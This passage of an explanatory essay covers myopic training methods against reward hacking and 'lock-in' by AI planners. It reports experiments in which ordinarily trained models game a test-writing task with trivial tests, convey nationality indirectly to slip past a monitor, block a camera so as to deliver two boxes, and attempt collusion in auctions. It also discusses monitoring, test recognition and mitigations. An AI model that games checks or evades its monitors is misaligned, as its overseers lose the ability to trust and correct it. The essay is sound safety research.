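Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing the approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, overseers ask whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, since it rules out any strategy the overseers could not carry out. The researchers expect that overseers will often do better to estimate a step's value on the assumption that the model will continue the task. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but the traders might foresee that an unwanted trick will earn a high score and raise their estimate without mentioning the trick. A market in next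 quarter's maintenance scores would have the same flaw, because traders would count the benefit of a simplified factory. Simulating the results is less safe still, and passing back the observed results turns the method into ordinary reinforcement learning.

The three test environments include the test-writing and loan tasks. In the test-writing task, the ordinary version had learned an extreme form of the trick after about 500 training steps. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The myopic version wrote a program that sorted the list.

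The loan task shows more clearly that myopic training can lower the measured score. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. An applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Across five runs, the myopic version reached roughly that level, while the ordinary version exceeded it by using nationality. In one run of the experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary version still conveyed nationality indirectly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

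The third environment is a small grid in which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and each step loses 0.01. The agent is meant to deliver only one box, so a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. In ten runs of each method with a neural network, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while the myopic method converged on delivering one box. The researchers based the approval on the value of following an ideal policy, which they could calculate because the grid is so simple.

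They also added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. The agent then had to look further ahead to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, though it avoided blocking the camera better than it did with very noisy approval. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Myopic training removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. That is encouraging for a developer whose planner has already learned lock-in, although a factory is much more complex than the grid used in these tests.

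A fourth environment, reported only in an appendix, was closer to a series of separate requests. Two agents competed in several auctions per episode, and each could afford to bid more than the other in exactly half of them. The myopic version learned from one auction at a time. The ordinary version could learn from the whole series, and the researchers expected its agents to take turns winning at very low prices. These agents tried such arrangements but did not settle on them, and agents in both versions ended up bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up. The auctions provide no evidence that myopic training prevents coordination, because ordinary training did not produce lasting coordination either.

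The method's main drawback is that it loses good strategies along with bad ones. If the approval equals the value that would follow if an expert took over, the resulting policy is provably at least as good as the expert's. But the overseer can't reward a plan for benefits they don't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that top players at first took for a mistake. For the systems of January 2025, they preferred more monitoring to this method, but they expected monitoring to become insufficient as systems grew more capable.

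The method also doesn't prevent the planner from tricking the engineer within a single step. A plan scores well if it merely looks good to the engineer, so training gives the planner an incentive to influence the engineer's judgement of it. Each request therefore has to be small enough for the engineer to assess, which is difficult if one plan covers a year of rebuilding.

Past results can still gradually influence training through the overseer. An engineer who notices that simplified factories have had good years may start to approve more lock-in plans. The approvals would then come to reflect outcomes, even though no individual score changes after the fact. A developer can reduce this effect by giving overseers written criteria that include the range of products, and by not rating overseers on later maintenance scores.

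### Full resets and frozen weights

A full reset removes, rather than hides, the training incentive to affect later requests. If every training request comes from a fixed collection of simulated factories, a plan can't affect later requests. The developer can also compare checkpoints on that collection.

The reset has to be complete. Nobody can reset a real factory, so the method depends on a simulator, and the planner may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The developer will also want to update the collection as real factories change. If new examples come from the service's own clients, past plans affect which factories are included. This does not reward any individual plan, but comparing an old version of the planner on the old collection with a new version on the new one could still favour lock-in.

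Freezing a planner's weights while it is in service is simpler. A plan then cannot cause an update to the planner that wrote it, and the latest results cannot mislead a learner that keeps running averages. But the planner also stops adapting. Wei Dai's account of counterfactual oracles includes continuous learning because a system that keeps learning can eventually adjust to changes in its requests.

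Freezing the planner keeps its effects on later requests out of training only until the next release. Those effects enter training if the developer then filters the logs for good years or chooses a new version by its quarterly average. A frozen planner can also carry notes between requests, and it keeps any far-sighted goal it had when the developer froze it.

### Tests with a known gain

Krueger and colleagues intend their unit tests partly to help developers diagnose which of these measures a training process needs. Each test contains a known and easily found gain from shaping later tasks, so the tests assess the training process rather than a finished planner. A developer can use them to compare processes before applying one to an expensive model.

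To test a planning service, the developer would run a simulated version of the two-plan factory through the service's whole training process, including its stored records, choice of checkpoints and release rule. A useful control is a second factory where lock-in plans still lose half a point but a coin toss decides how easy the next request is. The immediate scores are the same in both factories, but lock-in leads to higher rewards later only in the original. If lock-in becomes more common in the original than in the control, the training process is responding to the later reward.

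Varying the immediate effect of lock-in helps separate a systematic push toward it from noise. Gradient training may hide a weak push if lock-in loses half a point now, but even a weak push should show up over many runs if lock-in loses nothing now.

One successful run is weak evidence that a process is reliable. The Q-learner failed in a third of its runs, and at that rate five runs would all pass about 13% of the time and ten runs about 2%. If a process failed only once in 20 runs, a developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Because the Q-learner failed only after an unfavourable start, the developer should also include starts in which the factory is already simplified and the records already favour lock-in.

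Simple tests can also mislead. Context swapping did well on both simple tests but failed on the simulated news site, so a developer who relied on those tests would have adopted a measure that did not work for dissimilar clients. The test factories should therefore differ from one another about as much as the real ones do.

The developer should also keep the tests out of training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. If a planner loses points whenever it chooses lock-in during a recognisable test, it may learn to recognise the test.

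None of these measures reliably prevents a trained planner from acquiring a goal that extends beyond its episode. They act on what training rewards, and they cover different parts of it:

| Measure | Credit in gradient updates | State carried between requests | Selection among planners | Retraining after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | Blocks credit for a planner's own later requests | Blocks the correlation if clients are similar | Blocks it for planners running at the same time | No protection if one version serves all clients |
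| Training on unused plans | Blocks it | Scored requests still reflect earlier plans | Blocks it if all versions answer the same requests | Blocks it for refitting, but not for releases chosen by results |
| Sealed episodes | Blocks it if scores are final before plans leave | Later requests still reflect earlier plans | No protection if records cover many episodes | No protection if later results change the scores |
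| Advance approval | Blocks credit from actual later results | Blocks it if overseers compare plans for the same request | No protection if results decide which planner stays | Blocks it for refitting if scores are never revised |
| Full resets | Blocks it | Blocks it if the reset is complete | Blocks it if all planners get the same situations | No protection once real logs enter training |
| Frozen weights | Blocks it during service | Notes and altered factories remain | No protection | No protection |
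| Tests with a known gain | Can detect it | Can detect it if the test includes stored records | Can detect it if the test includes the selection rule | Can detect it if the test includes the release cycle |
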